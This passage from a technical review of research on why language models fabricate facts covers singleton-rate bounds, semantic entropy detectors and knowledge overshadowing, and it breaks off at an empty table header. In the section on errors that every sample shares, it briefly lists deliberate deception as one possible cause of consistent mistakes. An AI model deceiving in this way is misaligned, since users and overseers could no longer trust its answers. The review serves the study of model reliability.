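Theorem 3 applies this to facts with no pattern. Each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a list in which every answer is equally likely, and the answer to one question gives no information about any other. There is only one way to write each answer. The text may also abstain, with a probability that depends on the question. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. For any training method, with probability of at least 99%,

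error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

Training can't depend on the answers to questions that never appear in the corpus, so the proof can treat those answers as if they were drawn after training. Whatever the model accepts or rejects, its decisions on those questions will be right half the time on average. Its misclassification rate is therefore at least half the share of text that answers unseen questions. Theorem 2 doubles this rate, which raises the bound to the whole share, and the singleton rate estimates that share.

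The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that is perfectly calibrated and, with probability of at least 99%, has

error rate ≤ sr − sr/(M + 1) + 13/√N

where M is the largest number of wrong answers. The algorithm memorizes every answer it has seen. For an unseen question, it abstains as often as the text does and otherwise picks an answer at random.

The table applies both formulas to birthdays, with a singleton rate of 0.20, 364 wrong dates and no miscalibration.

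| Training examples | Minimum error rate for any method | Maximum for the calibrated algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | None (the formula is negative) | 0.33 |
| 1 million | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 100 million | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 10 billion | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The minimum stays at zero until the corpus has about 330,000 examples. With a very large corpus, both limits are close to the singleton rate. OpenAI's summary is that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of them wrong. This is therefore a good approximation only for large corpora.

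The calibrated algorithm remembers the one-off birthdays perfectly, and all its errors concern people whose birthdays never appear in the training data. The one-offs matter only because they indicate how often such people would appear in further text. Hron and colleagues found that real networks need many exposures to learn a fact reliably, so a real base model can also invent birthdays that appeared once in its training data. Theorem 3 guarantees only the errors on birthdays that never appeared.

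The bound is uninformative for many other questions. Country capitals appear so often in training data that their singleton rate is about zero. The bound is also uninformative when a question has few possible answers, because the term 2/m is then large. If the composer from Graz could only have been born in one of three cities, m would be 2 and the term would be 1. His case also violates the assumption that all possible answers are equally likely, since an Austrian composer is more likely to have been born in Vienna than in Linz.

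Adding examples of "I don't know" to the corpus wouldn't stop a calibrated model from inventing facts. The model abstains on a question roughly as often as the writers of its training text did, and their abstentions depended on what they knew, not on what the model has learned. If obituaries always give a date of birth, a model that continues an obituary will give one too, even if it hasn't learned the right date.

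The theorems don't make fabrication inevitable for a finished chatbot. OpenAI describes a simple system that never fabricates: it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". The bound doesn't apply to this system because it isn't built to match the distribution of text. Post-training can also move a model away from matching that distribution, and Kalai and Vempala expected it to reduce fabrication but make the model less calibrated. The theorems explain why a base model fabricates, and the *Nature* paper attributes continued fabrication in finished chatbots to scoring that rewards guesses.

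### Invented references

Made-up books and articles are among the best-known fabrications, and the singleton argument doesn't explain them. Authors and publishers want people to notice their work, so a typical article appears on its author's web page and CV, in indexes and in other articles' reference lists. Kalai and Vempala therefore expected few publications to appear only once in the training data, and concluded that there is no statistical reason for a base model to invent them. Yet when OpenAI's researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, all three gave a wrong title and a wrong year.

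The *Nature* paper suggests that poor models could be a cause of fabricated answers. A network may be unable to represent a set of facts well, or it may be able to but fit them badly. A database built from the same text would be more reliable. Letter counting is a clearer example of a poor model. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it processes the word as a few tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

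The reduction also covers poor models. If even the best setting of a network's weights misjudges some share of responses, the error rate is at least about twice that share. But the paper doesn't estimate this share for references, so the explanation remains a conjecture. Invented references are consistent with the theory, but they don't support it, because the theory sets only a lower bound on the error rate. They fit better with the coverage experiments, in which networks forgot facts or ran out of capacity to store them.

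### Varying the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025; final version February 2026), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on data they controlled. They repeated each fact a random number of times, drawn from a Pareto distribution, in which a few items are very frequent and most are rare. By changing the distribution's shape, they could vary the corpus from one with many repeated facts to one in which almost every fact appeared only once.

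Their first models were bigrams, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. The training data were 10,000 film records, each giving an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. A bigram model fabricates by joining parts of different records, for instance by giving a film the wrong director. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

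Even when every training fact was a one-off, the models fabricated only half the time. This is consistent with the 2024 bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the model and the data, so they use the theorem to predict the direction of the effect but not its exact size.

The rise is weak evidence for the theory specifically, because the coverage view also predicts more errors when facts are repeated less. A more distinctive implication of the theory is that, at a fixed singleton rate, a model can fabricate less by becoming less calibrated. Miao and Kearns tested this by giving extra weight to a few training examples. In the bigram models, counting 312 of the 5,000 records in the corpus twice (about 6%) halved fabrication in some cases.

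They then fine-tuned four small language models on 10,000 invented biographies. The main experiment used T5-Small and a singleton rate of 27.65%. When they repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times for the last third of training, fabrication fell by roughly 40%.

Miao and Kearns measured accuracy separately, by prompting the model to complete a fact such as a named person's birthday. After the repetition began, accuracy improved slightly and then settled at about its earlier level. In a run without the repetition, accuracy kept slowly improving while fabrication stayed high. The intervention therefore reduced fabrication but lost the accuracy gains that ordinary training would have added. The abstract's claim that accuracy was maintained is true only in comparison with the level just before the intervention.

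The fabrication rate came from biographies that the model generated freely. A model can lower that rate by writing more often about the people whose facts it has learned best, and Miao and Kearns warn that their model may favor the repeated examples. This would do little for a user who asks about a particular obscure person. Accuracy on prompted facts stayed flat, which suggests that the model hadn't learned much more about such people.

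It is also unclear whether miscalibration caused the drop in fabrication. The model may have fabricated less because repeating examples lowered the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns treat that rate as fixed, but counting 500 examples ten times each turns a corpus of 10,000 into one of 14,500 and lowers the rate from 28% to about 18%.

The method's effect also depended on the type of model. Repetition late in training reduced fabrication in the two T5 models but increased it in two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Repetition early in training reduced fabrication in the GPT-2 models by only 8% to 10%, and repetition at both stages had little or no effect on any of the four models. These results are a good reason to question the routine removal of all duplicates from training data, but they don't yet establish a method for large models.

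### Statements outside the corpus

Giving up calibration is not enough on its own to stop a model from fabricating, as Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation*. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. A model that fabricates must innovate, since the theory assumes that everything in the training data is true. Conversely, if unseen statements are all equally likely to be true and few of them are, a model that innovates will almost certainly fabricate, whether or not it is calibrated.

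Their work also shows how much the 2024 theorem depends on regularity, the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in future text. Without the second part of this assumption, Kalai and Vempala's bound contains an error term that grows with the corpus. The bound becomes vacuous once the number of documents exceeds |U|/K − 1, where |U| is the number of unseen statements and K is the largest possible number of true ones. If there are a thousand unseen statements for every true one, the bound is vacuous for any corpus of more than 999 documents. One might then hope that a large enough corpus would eliminate fabrication.

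Das and Srivastava's bounds don't weaken as the corpus grows. With the same ratio of a thousand to one, at least 98% of the probability a model gives to unseen statements falls on false ones, with 95% confidence. Das and Srivastava also prove a weaker bound that holds with 99.9% confidence, where both older bounds are vacuous. A model can spread its probability over many unseen statements, nearly all of which are false, or concentrate it on a few, which are almost certainly false too.

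These bounds require knowing how often the model innovates. When Das and Srivastava express them in terms of missing mass, as Kalai and Vempala did, the bounds become weaker by a factor of K + 1. With a million true facts and a missing mass of 20%, the guaranteed minimum fabrication rate is less than one output in five million. This rules out a rate of zero but gives almost no indication of how often a real model will fabricate.

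In this framework, a model can completely avoid inventing facts only by never producing a statement from outside its corpus. That would also exclude the true conclusions that models reach but their corpus doesn't state. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's assumptions leave almost no probability for such conclusions. If every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and nearly all are false, no training method can favor the true ones.

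They replace this assumption with a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but neither confirm nor rule out. If each of these statements has an even chance of being true, a model's output on the frontier will contain, on average, one discovery for every falsehood. A higher singleton rate then raises the limit on both discoveries and fabrications. When Uzunoglu and colleagues varied the singleton rate in training data for materials science and genomics, models trained on more one-off facts recovered more results that postdated their original training data. The effect weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated.

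A model can also correctly infer some ordinary facts that are missing from its training data, such as the country of a village whose name suggests where it is. For such facts, the singleton rate overstates how much a calibrated model must fabricate. It is a better guide for birthdays, because other people's dates give no clue to a missing one. Measures that keep a model close to its corpus, such as repeating some training examples, could also suppress some of its correct inferences, a risk that Miao and Kearns raise but didn't test.

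## The view that fabrication is guessing and shows as a wide spread

The singleton rate sets a minimum for how often a calibrated model fabricates, but it doesn't show which answers are fabricated. Some researchers try to identify those from the model's own probabilities. They view fabrication as guessing, so they expect a model to give the same answer every time if it has learned a fact, and different plausible answers if it hasn't. The three dates that a chatbot gave for Adam Kalai's birthday fit this pattern.

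If this view is right, anyone can detect a fabrication without a reference work or the training text, by asking a question several times and seeing how much the answers vary. The full view is that a model's answers spread out when, and only when, it lacks a fact. This view is still current. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, from April 2026, treats incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model has no stable belief about it.

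### Two hundred answers to each question

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested this idea at Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They wrote, "One hypothesis about model hallucinations is that they are diverse." They expected low entropy on questions a model could answer and high entropy on the rest.

They sampled 200 answers to each question at temperature 1 and estimated the entropy by averaging the negative log probability that the model gave to each answer's exact string of tokens. On TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, a 52-billion-parameter model had lower average entropy on the questions it got right than on those it got wrong, as the hypothesis predicts.

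On HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions and a program checks whether they work, low answer entropy still went with success, but it separated solved from unsolved problems less well as models grew. The larger models solved harder problems and often wrote many different programs that all worked. A variant of the test, which put 30 answers into one text and measured how predictable that text was, had the same weakness. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that answer entropy isn't a robust sign of whether a model knows something, especially for larger models, and had more success asking a model to judge its own answers.

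This result is stronger evidence against the measure than against the hypothesis. The decline that worried them was on code, where a working function can be written in many ways, unlike a question about someone's birthday, which has one correct answer. Their measure also counts "Darwin" and "It was Darwin" as different answers, which raises the entropy even when the model isn't guessing.

### Entropy over meanings

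*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy to deal with the wording problem. Suppose a model that must name the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over wordings is 0.94 nats, the same as if the second answer were "Rome". Semantic entropy adds the two Paris answers together, which gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33 nats.

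The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one entails the other, given the question. A language model makes this judgment, and it only has to compare a new answer with one member of each existing group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, and compute the entropy over the groups.

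A simpler version, discrete semantic entropy, uses each group's share of the answers instead of the token probabilities, so it works on commercial models whose probabilities aren't available to users.

Suppose a model answers the question about the composer's birthplace ten times, in ten different wordings that all name Vienna. Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The semantic entropy is 0, because there is only one group. Now suppose that six of the ten answers name Vienna, three name Graz and one names Linz. The entropy over wordings is still 2.30 nats, but the semantic entropy is

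−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

This is close to the 0.94 nats of the composer's full distribution. The estimate is much further off for the obscure birthday. Ten samples from 365 equally likely dates will all differ about 88% of the time, which gives an estimate of 2.30 nats when the true entropy is 5.90. Ten samples can never give a discrete entropy above 2.30 nats, so a threshold of 3 nats would flag nothing, and any threshold has to be chosen to suit the number of samples.

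The method also depends on how accurately answers are grouped by meaning. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generated answers by hand and found that their grouping model judged equivalence correctly 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a test based on conversations about a passage. Some grouping errors are hard to avoid. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post from the Oxford research group behind the method, describes a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames, where the system grouped "brain" with "central nervous system", although only the first is right. In another case, the system separated answers that dated the launch of a television service to 1998 from answers that gave the exact day, 1 October 1998, which made the model look uncertain even though its answers were compatible.

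The first paper's 2023 formula takes a plain average of −ln p over the groups. For the groups of six, three and one, this would give 1.34 nats, above the maximum entropy of 1.10 for three groups. The later paper's formula weights each group by its probability, as the definition of entropy requires, and OATML reports that it worked much better.

### The *Nature* study

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published the main test of the method in *Nature* as *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They limited their claim to confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. When they asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

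They used five sets of questions: TriviaQA, general knowledge from SQuAD, life sciences from BioASQ, real Google searches from NQ-Open, and elementary arithmetic problems from SVAMP. They took 400 test questions from each set and withheld any accompanying passages, because the models made too few errors to study when given the passages. The six models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model gave ten answers to each question at temperature 1, which the researchers used to compute the entropy, and one at temperature 0.1, which they marked right or wrong.

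They scored each method by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect method scores 1, and one that assigns confidence at random scores 0.5. The table gives averages over all 30 combinations of model and question set.

| Method | Basis of the score | AUROC |
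|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of ten answers over meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Probability the model gives to "true" when it judges its own answer | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Spread of ten answers over wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal state | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the gap of about 0.10 between semantic and naive entropy is good evidence that grouping by meaning helps. A score of 0.79 still means that about one pair in five is ranked in the wrong order.

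Farquhar and colleagues also inferred that confabulations are a main category of error, because semantic entropy did better than embedding regression even though it detects only arbitrary errors and embedding regression can in principle learn to detect any kind. The inference is plausible but weak, because the embedding regression classifier had only 400 training examples per question set and may have learned too little.

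The researchers also tested semantic entropy on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but no extensive biographies online. Resampling whole biographies helps little, because one version may describe the person's family and another their career. The researchers therefore split each biography into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. They then averaged the semantic entropy over each claim's questions. On 150 hand-checked claims, this detected errors better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true. It also beat a version of P(True) overall, though P(True) did slightly better when a system discarded more than 20% of claims, starting with the most suspect.

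### Cheaper estimates of the spread

OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computing as a single answer. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoided most of this extra computing by predicting the entropy from the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as they process each token. Their linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and converts it into the probability that the semantic entropy is high.

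To train a probe, the researchers recorded the hidden state for each question, sampled ten answers and labeled their entropy high or low. They needed no answer key, since the label depends only on how much the answers vary. Across models and question sets, the probes predicted the label with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. They did nearly as well using only the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. Some of the highest scores were for Llama 2 7B on BioASQ, probably because BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions. These allow few different answers, so a probe can score well just by recognizing the type of question.

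Another experiment is better evidence that the probes detect uncertainty. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50 nats. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data included no questions with passages.

The usual alternative is to train a probe directly on whether answers are right. On familiar kinds of question, the two types of probe detected errors about equally well. On unfamiliar kinds, probes trained on entropy did better by 2 to 11 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100), though they didn't match the full method with ten samples. The results support the guessing view in one respect, because they show that before a model begins to answer, its internal state already contains information about how much its answers will vary.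 But an entropy probe also learns the faults of entropy as a measure, since a question is labeled "low" even if the model gives the same wrong answer all ten times.

In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) still sampled answers, but used fewer of them. With two samples, the discrete method gives 0 if the answers agree and 0.69 nats if they don't. Two answers about the composer agree 45% of the time, and the estimated uncertainty is then 0.

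Their Bayesian method starts from a prior belief about how the probability is spread over meanings and updates it with each sample. Suppose there are three possible cities, each with a prior weight of one, and both samples name Vienna. The expected entropy is then 0.78 nats instead of 0, because two samples are too few to rule out the other cities. This is much closer to the true value of 0.94.

The method also uses the probability of each sampled answer. If one sample is "Canberra" with a probability of 0.97, all other answers share at most 0.03. With three possible cities, the entropy can't exceed 0.16 nats, so a single sample can be informative. Since the number of possible meanings is usually unknown, the researchers estimated it from 200 other questions in each set. The method can keep sampling until its estimate is precise enough, so difficult questions get more samples than easy ones.

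Overall, Ciosek and colleagues needed 59% as many samples as the earlier method to detect errors equally well. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, their AUROC was 0.74 with two samples, compared with 0.67 for the discrete method. With five samples, the scores were 0.76 and 0.73. For the larger and newer Mistral Small, every version of semantic entropy scored between 0.68 and 0.69 on TriviaQA with five samples. Better estimation made almost no difference there, which suggests that many of the remaining errors don't show up in the spread. Semantic entropy did better for Mistral Small on the other three datasets, so this isn't a general trend.

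### Many valid answers, and rare names

Grouping by meaning solves only part of the problem that Kadavath and colleagues found. If someone asks for a track from an album, a model that has learned the whole track list may name a different track each time. These answers differ in meaning, but all are right. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't distinguish uncertainty due to missing information from uncertainty inherent in the question.

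Chang, Peng and colleagues, in *REAL Sampling* (2025), proposed to separate entropy that indicates a risk of fabrication from entropy inherent in the text by comparing models of different sizes trained on the same text. If the next token should begin the name of a film's screenwriter, a larger model will be surer than a small one, so the entropy falls with size. But at the start of a new sentence, the entropy stays high at every size because many continuations are acceptable. The researchers fit a curve to the entropies and extend it to an imaginary model of infinite size. They treat the entropy that remains at that point as inherent in the text, and any excess in the actual model, the residual entropy, as a risk of fabrication.

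Running a whole family of models for every token would be slow, so Chang and colleagues trained a small model with 70 million parameters to predict the curve. They used its predictions to set the threshold for nucleus sampling, a common method that keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold and discards the rest. The threshold is exp(−residual entropy / T), where T is an adjustable constant. With T at 1, the method keeps every token when residual entropy is zero, but when it is 1 nat, the method keeps only the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches 37%.

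In automated tests, the new method produced more factual text for a given amount of variety. Human raters compared it with ordinary nucleus sampling on 100 continuations and significantly preferred it overall. On factual accuracy alone, they favored the new method in 26% of comparisons and nucleus sampling in 20.5%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The distinction is sound, but measuring it this way yields a small gain. In tests of error detection, adding residual entropy to a standard measure of how improbable a text is raised the average score only from 0.444 to 0.454.

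The approach also has trouble where coverage is thin. If the corpus never gives an obscure person's birthday, a larger model trained on it can't learn the date either. Entropy would stay near 5.90 nats at every model size, so the residual entropy would be close to zero and the method would treat the question as one with many valid answers. The small predictor might partly avoid this, because it can't memorize individual cases and treats similar contexts alike. If entropy usually falls with model size after "was born on", the predictor may predict a fall for the obscure person too. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that limited training data could keep even an infinitely large model from reaching the ideal distribution.

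Scores for single tokens have a different weakness. They often flag names that are rare but correct. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, built a data set called HalluEntity from 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They divided the text into 18,785 short units, such as a date, a place or a single word, and labeled each one as fabricated (about 15%) or not. They then used 17 open models to calculate uncertainty scores for every unit.

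With Llama 3 8B, the improbability of the tokens and the entropy at each step each had an AUROC of 0.57, not much better than chance. At the best threshold, only 17% to 18% of the flagged units were fabricated, barely more than in the text as a whole. The scores were often high for names, including correct ones such as the film title *A Bronx Tale*. The models' scores were also highest for the first few words of a sentence and fell later, while the fabrication rate rose from 9% in the first six words to 36% in the last six.

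The best of the five methods, Focus, reached an AUROC of 0.78. It scores only names and other key words, adjusts for how rare a word is in ordinary text, and carries uncertainty forward from earlier words the network draws on. Even so, 62% of the units it flagged were not fabricated, and it missed about a third of the fabricated ones.

This is strong evidence against using raw token scores as a detector, but weaker evidence against the guessing view. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, while the scores came from other models. A high score therefore shows that Llama gave a name a low probability, but doesn't show that ChatGPT was guessing when it wrote the name. Yeh and colleagues also couldn't include semantic entropy, because it gives one score to a whole answer. The biography test by Farquhar and colleagues shows that semantic entropy can work on single claims, though not on single words.

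### Errors that every sample shares

Repeated sampling can't reveal an error that appears in every sample. Farquhar made this point when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the *Nature* study: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." OATML lists several possible causes of such mistakes, including false facts in the training data, training that doesn't carry over to a new setting, and deliberate deception. Farquhar and colleagues reply that these errors arise differently and need different remedies.

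The reply is reasonable, but it changes the claim. If a confabulation is defined as an error that varies from sample to sample, its wide spread follows from the definition and is not a finding. The important figure is the share of fabricated answers that vary in this way, which an AUROC doesn't measure. Ten samples about the composer will usually disagree, but when the model makes a confident error, they will nearly always give the same wrong answer.

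Long responses can produce agreement of this kind even when the first error was a guess. Once a model has written that the composer was born in Vienna, a Viennese school and a Viennese teacher become likely continuations. In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (July 2026), Chakrabarti tested whether semantic entropy detects these later errors. Qwen3 models wrote long answers to open-ended questions, and Claude checked each claim using web searches. Chakrabarti then compared the first fabrication in each run of false claims with those that directly followed it.

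| Qwen3 model | Semantic entropy, first fabrication | Semantic entropy, later fabrications | Number of first fabrications | Number of later fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the later fabrications than for the first ones in every model. Across the four models, the later fabrications were nearly four times as common, although the ratio fell from 6.0 in the smallest model to 2.2 in the largest.

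Chakrabarti explains the drop by comparing each model with a stronger one. For every candidate token, let δ be the logarithm of the model's probability minus the logarithm of the stronger model's. Averaging over tokens in proportion to the first model's probabilities gives

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

The variance, which Chakrabarti calls risk, measures how unevenly the two models disagree across the candidates. Calculating it requires the stronger model's probabilities, so a detector that uses only the first model cannot measure it directly. After a first fabrication, the first model's entropy fell by half within one token, while its disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to halve.

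To test whether this disagreement causes later errors, Chakrabarti adjusted the token probabilities to reduce the variance while keeping the average of δ fixed. The rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by 35% to 74% across six models from three families. The experiment is good causal evidence, but the stronger model must run at every step, so Chakrabarti presents the result as an upper bound rather than a practical method.

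The title's claim that reliability declines with size needs some qualification. On one set of open-ended questions, the largest Qwen3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, got worse faster over the course of a response than the smallest, but remained much more accurate throughout. Its estimated error rate rose from 11% at the start to roughly 28% by the end, a relative increase of 153%. The smallest model's rose from 63% to roughly 72%, a relative increase of 14%.

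The semantic entropy result is also narrower than the paper's description of detectors as "blind". Chakrabarti doesn't claim to have compared detectors, and the entropy comparison covers only false claims. If true claims have even lower semantic entropy, a detector with a lower threshold could still find many of the later fabrications, but it would also flag more true claims.

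## The view that a stronger association displaces the right answer

When a model gives the same wrong answer on every attempt, it doesn't seem to be guessing. Some researchers attribute such errors to rival associations that the model learned in training. In their view, a fact's rarity matters less than how much weaker it is than a rival that the same question evokes. For example, so many documents link "Austrian composer" with Vienna that the link can outweigh a few concert notices that mention Graz.

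The strongest version of this view holds that the model has learned the right fact and would state it in reply to a simpler question, but that a more suggestive question leads it to put most of the probability on a wrong answer. The view also predicts that adding training text about the wrong answer will cause more errors, even if coverage of the right fact stays the same. The coverage view gives no reason to expect this, because it is only about the right fact.

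### Adding up associations

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) studied an early version of the idea, concerning reading, in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. They asked LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B whether one statement implied another. In one test they replaced the first statement's predicate at random, so that the right answer was almost always no. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't imply that he is a politician from Texas. The models were about twice as likely to wrongly answer yes when they judged the second statement true on its own. In these cases a memorized statement had displaced the evidence in the prompt. These models are now old, and misjudging an implication isn't the same as inventing a fact, but later studies apply the same idea to answers from memory.

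Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, define the strength of an association as the logarithm of how many times more often a phrase appears in outputs to prompts containing a particular trigger than in all outputs. If a singer's name appears in 1% of all outputs but in 20% of outputs to prompts containing the trigger, the strength is ln 20, or about 3.0. If triggers act independently, their strengths add up. A wrong answer that is about as common overall as the right one is then more likely to appear than the right one when its total strength is higher.

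The same arithmetic applies to guessing. With two candidate answers, the difference between their totals is the logarithm of the odds between them. If the totals are equal, each answer has a probability of 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69 nats. If the wrong answer's total is higher by 4, its probability is 0.98 and the entropy falls to 0.09 nats. The composer example falls between these cases, since Vienna's total is higher than Graz's by ln(0.60/0.25), or 0.88.

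In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the open model Olmo-7B completes a text about a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo fits, but the model may write Elton John, who was born in England. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" makes Elton John more likely despite the word "never", because he composed songs for that film.

To find the triggers of an error, the researchers kept some of a prompt's tokens, replaced the rest and counted how often the error returned. They then searched Olmo's training corpus, Dolma, for documents containing each trigger and calculated what share also contained the wrong answer. The correlation between this share and the rate at which the error returned was 0.72. This is good evidence that such errors reflect which words occur together in the training text. The correlation doesn't show that the right answer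 had a weaker association, because the comparison covers only the wrong answers.

### Knowledge overshadowing

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) compare two groups of training statements that share some wording but differ in a distinctive part and in the answer. Overshadowing occurs when a prompt contains the smaller group's distinctive part but the model gives the larger group's answer. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) describes this as dominant knowledge suppressing subordinate knowledge when both are associated with the same background.

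Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "A famous singer in North Korea is" with "Kim Jong Un". Only the word "singer" is distinctive, and the other six words would fit a sentence about a politician equally well. If the model gives "singer" too little weight, it in effect completes "A famous … in North Korea is", for which Kim is a likely answer. The relative length of this prompt is the total number of words divided by the number of distinctive ones, or 7/1 = 7. Relative popularity is the number of statements in the larger group divided by the number in the smaller.

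Their measure of fabrication, R, is also a ratio. It is how often the model gives the common answer to the rarer prompt, divided by how often it gives the common answer to the prompt where that answer is correct. If these rates are 45% and 90%, R is 0.5.

To control all of this, the researchers trained models from scratch on strings of randomly chosen tokens. They varied relative popularity from 2 to 100, relative length from 1 to 100, and model size from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, changing one at a time. In each case R rose in a straight line with the logarithm:

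R = α log(P/P₀), R = β log(L/L₀), R = γ log(S/S₀)

Here P is relative popularity, L is relative length, S is model size, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. Under this law, each doubling of P raises the rate of wrong answers by the same amount, so going from 2 to 4 rival statements for every right one raises it as much as going from 50 to 100. The law can't hold indefinitely, since the rate can't exceed 100%.

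The popularity result matters most in the dispute with the coverage view. In the data sets Zhang and colleagues describe, the smaller group is a single statement, and they raise the ratio by adding statements to the larger group. Fabrication therefore increased while direct coverage of the right fact stayed constant.

The effect of model size is harder to interpret. In the studies of real training text, larger models answered more questions correctly, but in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, they more often gave the common answer in place of the rare one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress what they learn more efficiently and so merge rare patterns into common ones. But the comparison mixes model families with different designs, and random tokens lack most of what a larger model gains from ordinary text.

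They next fine-tuned existing models on invented facts in ordinary English. In one set of six questions about where an event happened, the answer was Dubai for five and Istanbul for the sixth. The model tended to answer Dubai whatever the event. The lines fitted to the random-token models predicted the fabrication rates of the fine-tuned models with an average relative error of 8.0%, which is like predicting 54% when the actual rate is 50%. The predictions were close, but both experiments used small data sets with the same artificial structure.

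The Dubai example also reveals a gap in the argument. A model that had learned only that the answer is usually Dubai, like the ideal guesser in Zucchet and colleagues' study, would behave the same way. R corrects for failure to learn the common facts but doesn't show whether the model ever learned the rare one.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence from a real corpus, Dolma, has a similar weakness. When they asked Olmo for outstanding male nurses, it listed soccer players, and when they asked for female AI scientists, its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. In all five examples they report, the requested category appeared less often in Dolma than the one that displaced it. But female AI scientists had no mentions at all, compared with 431 for the other category, so thin coverage explains that error just as well.

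### Choosing between two scientists

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether models have the facts they fail to use. Their theory divides answering into paths. Each path begins with a cue in the prompt, leads to a relation to look up, and ends in an answer. An answer's probability is the sum over all paths of the path's weight times the probability it gives that answer. With one correct path and one shortcut, they derive approximately

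P(shortcut answer)/P(right answer) ≳ (frequency of shortcut path/frequency of correct path) × c

where c is at least 1 and compares how strongly each path favors its own answer. The shortcut therefore wins if it was more frequent in training.

This result depends on the assumption that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the relative weights of the two paths. But the prompt contains the information that rules out the shortcut, so this takes for granted much of what the theory should explain. In a more general version, the prompt can raise or lower each path's weight by a factor of up to B, and the shortcut is certain to dominate only if its frequency advantage exceeds B². If B is 3, for example, the shortcut must have been more than nine times as frequent to be certain to dominate.

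For the test, the researchers collected profiles of 9,090 scientists and selected the most similar pairs. Gemini wrote a description that fits both scientists in a pair, followed by a fact that rules one out. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Edward Witten and Albert Einstein, and the answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers used two probes to ask whether each man received the prize.

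The table shows the results for 2,925 questions. "Low" and "high" refer to how much the model reasons before answering.

| Model and setting | Errors | Both probes right | Errors when both probes right | Share of all errors with both probes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
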